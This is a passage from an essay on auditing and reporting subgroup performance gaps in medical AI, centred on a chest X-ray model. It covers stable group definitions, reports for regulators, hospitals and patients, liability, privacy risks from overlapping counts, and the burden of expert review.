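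A group carried forward must keep the same definition. For the X-ray clusters, the hospital has to save the fitted mixture model and use it to assign new patients. If it refits the model, cluster 10 may contain quite different people. To decide whether a cluster from a new search is really new, the hospital can run the old and new models on the same images and count how many members the cluster shares with each old one.

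Updating the model also changes who is in each group, because its predictions help define the groups. Suppose an update stops half of the false alarms in A10. The patients it helps now have low scores, so many of them move to other groups. Those who stay are mostly patients it did not help, so A10 looks about as bad as before. The hospital should keep using the old model's predictions to assign patients to groups, at least until it has compared the two versions on the same people.

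### Three readers

A regulator has to judge the search as well as the findings, so it needs the whole record, including the protocol, the groups that failed the holdout test, exact counts, the rule or software that defines each group, and the raw and adjusted gaps.

A hospital needs to know which groups have been confirmed, how to recognise their members, and what thresholds should trigger action. Ardic and Dinc suggest giving hospitals a short card that clinicians can open in the software and a longer file for the people who buy and oversee it. They also recommend naming who is responsible for monitoring and who has the authority to act. A hospital can also run its own search for subgroups, since the X-ray method requires only the model's outputs and a separate embedding network.

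A label for patients should contain only what a patient can use. For the X-ray model, it might read:

> This software looks for an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. In testing, it missed about half of the enlarged hearts. Among people without an enlarged heart, it raised false alarms for about 6 in 100 people overall and about 11 in 100 Black people. You can ask whether a doctor will also read your X-ray.

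The label leaves out A6 because nobody can tell patients whether they belong to it. It leaves out pacemakers too, because no one has yet shown that they cause the false alarms.

### Objections and replies

A long list of discovered groups could cause readers to overlook results for the people whom discrimination law protects. The X-ray study gives some reason for this concern, since the difference for Black patients appears in the named table but in none of the cluster descriptions. Putting the named table first and requiring every row in it would largely prevent such oversights. Limiting the number of discovered groups would also help, provided the developer states how many more the search returned.

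Developers could also choose settings with which the search finds nothing. *FairTree* (2026), a paper on another search method, warns that badly chosen cut-points for a variable such as age can hide a small failing group. New York's hiring law gives auditors considerable discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that employers may leave historical data out of an audit as long as they disclose it. The law also does not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) concludes that such gaps let employers define the scope narrowly.

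Fixing the protocol in advance stops a developer from trying settings until the weak groups disappear, but the developer could still choose a search that is poor at finding them. To test the search, the developer would plant weak groups of known size, run the same search, and report how many it finds. A report that the search found no weak groups is much stronger evidence if it adds that the search recovered, for example, 43 of 50 planted ones. The regulator should set the size of the planted groups, because a developer could otherwise plant ones that are easy to find.

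Liability is the most serious obstacle to publishing such a report. If a manufacturer discloses that its device performs poorly for a subgroup, anyone in that subgroup whom the device later harms can use the disclosure as evidence. The duty to disclose known risks already gives manufacturers a reason not to look for such subgroups. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, describes a compromise from US accounting, where the body that inspects audit firms does not publish certain defects if the firm fixes them within 12 months. The paper also suggests a register of AI audits that offers summaries to the public or to approved readers.

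A year of secrecy is less suitable in medicine than in accounting, because patients in the weak group would continue to receive wrong results. A regulator could let a manufacturer delay publication but require it to tell hospitals immediately. The benefits of publication are also uncertain. *Outsider Oversight* cites one study in which food businesses complied better after a law required disclosure of inspection results, and others that found such schemes ineffective.

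Not knowing about a disparity does not always protect a company from liability. Under US employment law, an employer can be liable for failing to adopt an alternative practice that would have reduced a disparity. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) argues that employers might therefore become legally required to use readily available methods for reducing bias. That law does not cover medical devices, but a court could similarly ask whether a manufacturer should have run an easy, well-known check that it skipped.

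Unexplained groups may confuse doctors, who cannot do much with a warning about "group A6". Such a group belongs in the regulator's file until someone explains it or shows that flagging its members leads to better decisions. Leaving it out altogether would be worse, because the next investigator would have to find it again.

Small groups can expose patients, since a description that combines a rare ethnicity with a pacemaker might point to one person at a small hospital. Readers can also learn about patients by subtracting the counts of overlapping groups. The hospital study lists 1,137 patients with acute respiratory failure and 1,095 with acute respiratory failure but no bronchitis, so 42 patients had both conditions. If the difference were a single patient and the report gave the number of positive cases in each group, readers could work out that patient's outcome. Public versions should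 round the counts and omit groups that differ by only a few people, while the regulator keeps the exact figures.

Expert review takes time, and Ardic and Dinc warn that strict monitoring requirements can burden small hospitals most. They suggest less frequent reviews where risk and patient numbers are low. The developer can also shorten each review by first testing every candidate group on the holdout data, so that the expert examines only those that pass. Seven of the 15 X-ray groups had a significant difference in sensitivity, so at ten minutes each, a radiologist could review them in about 70 minutes.
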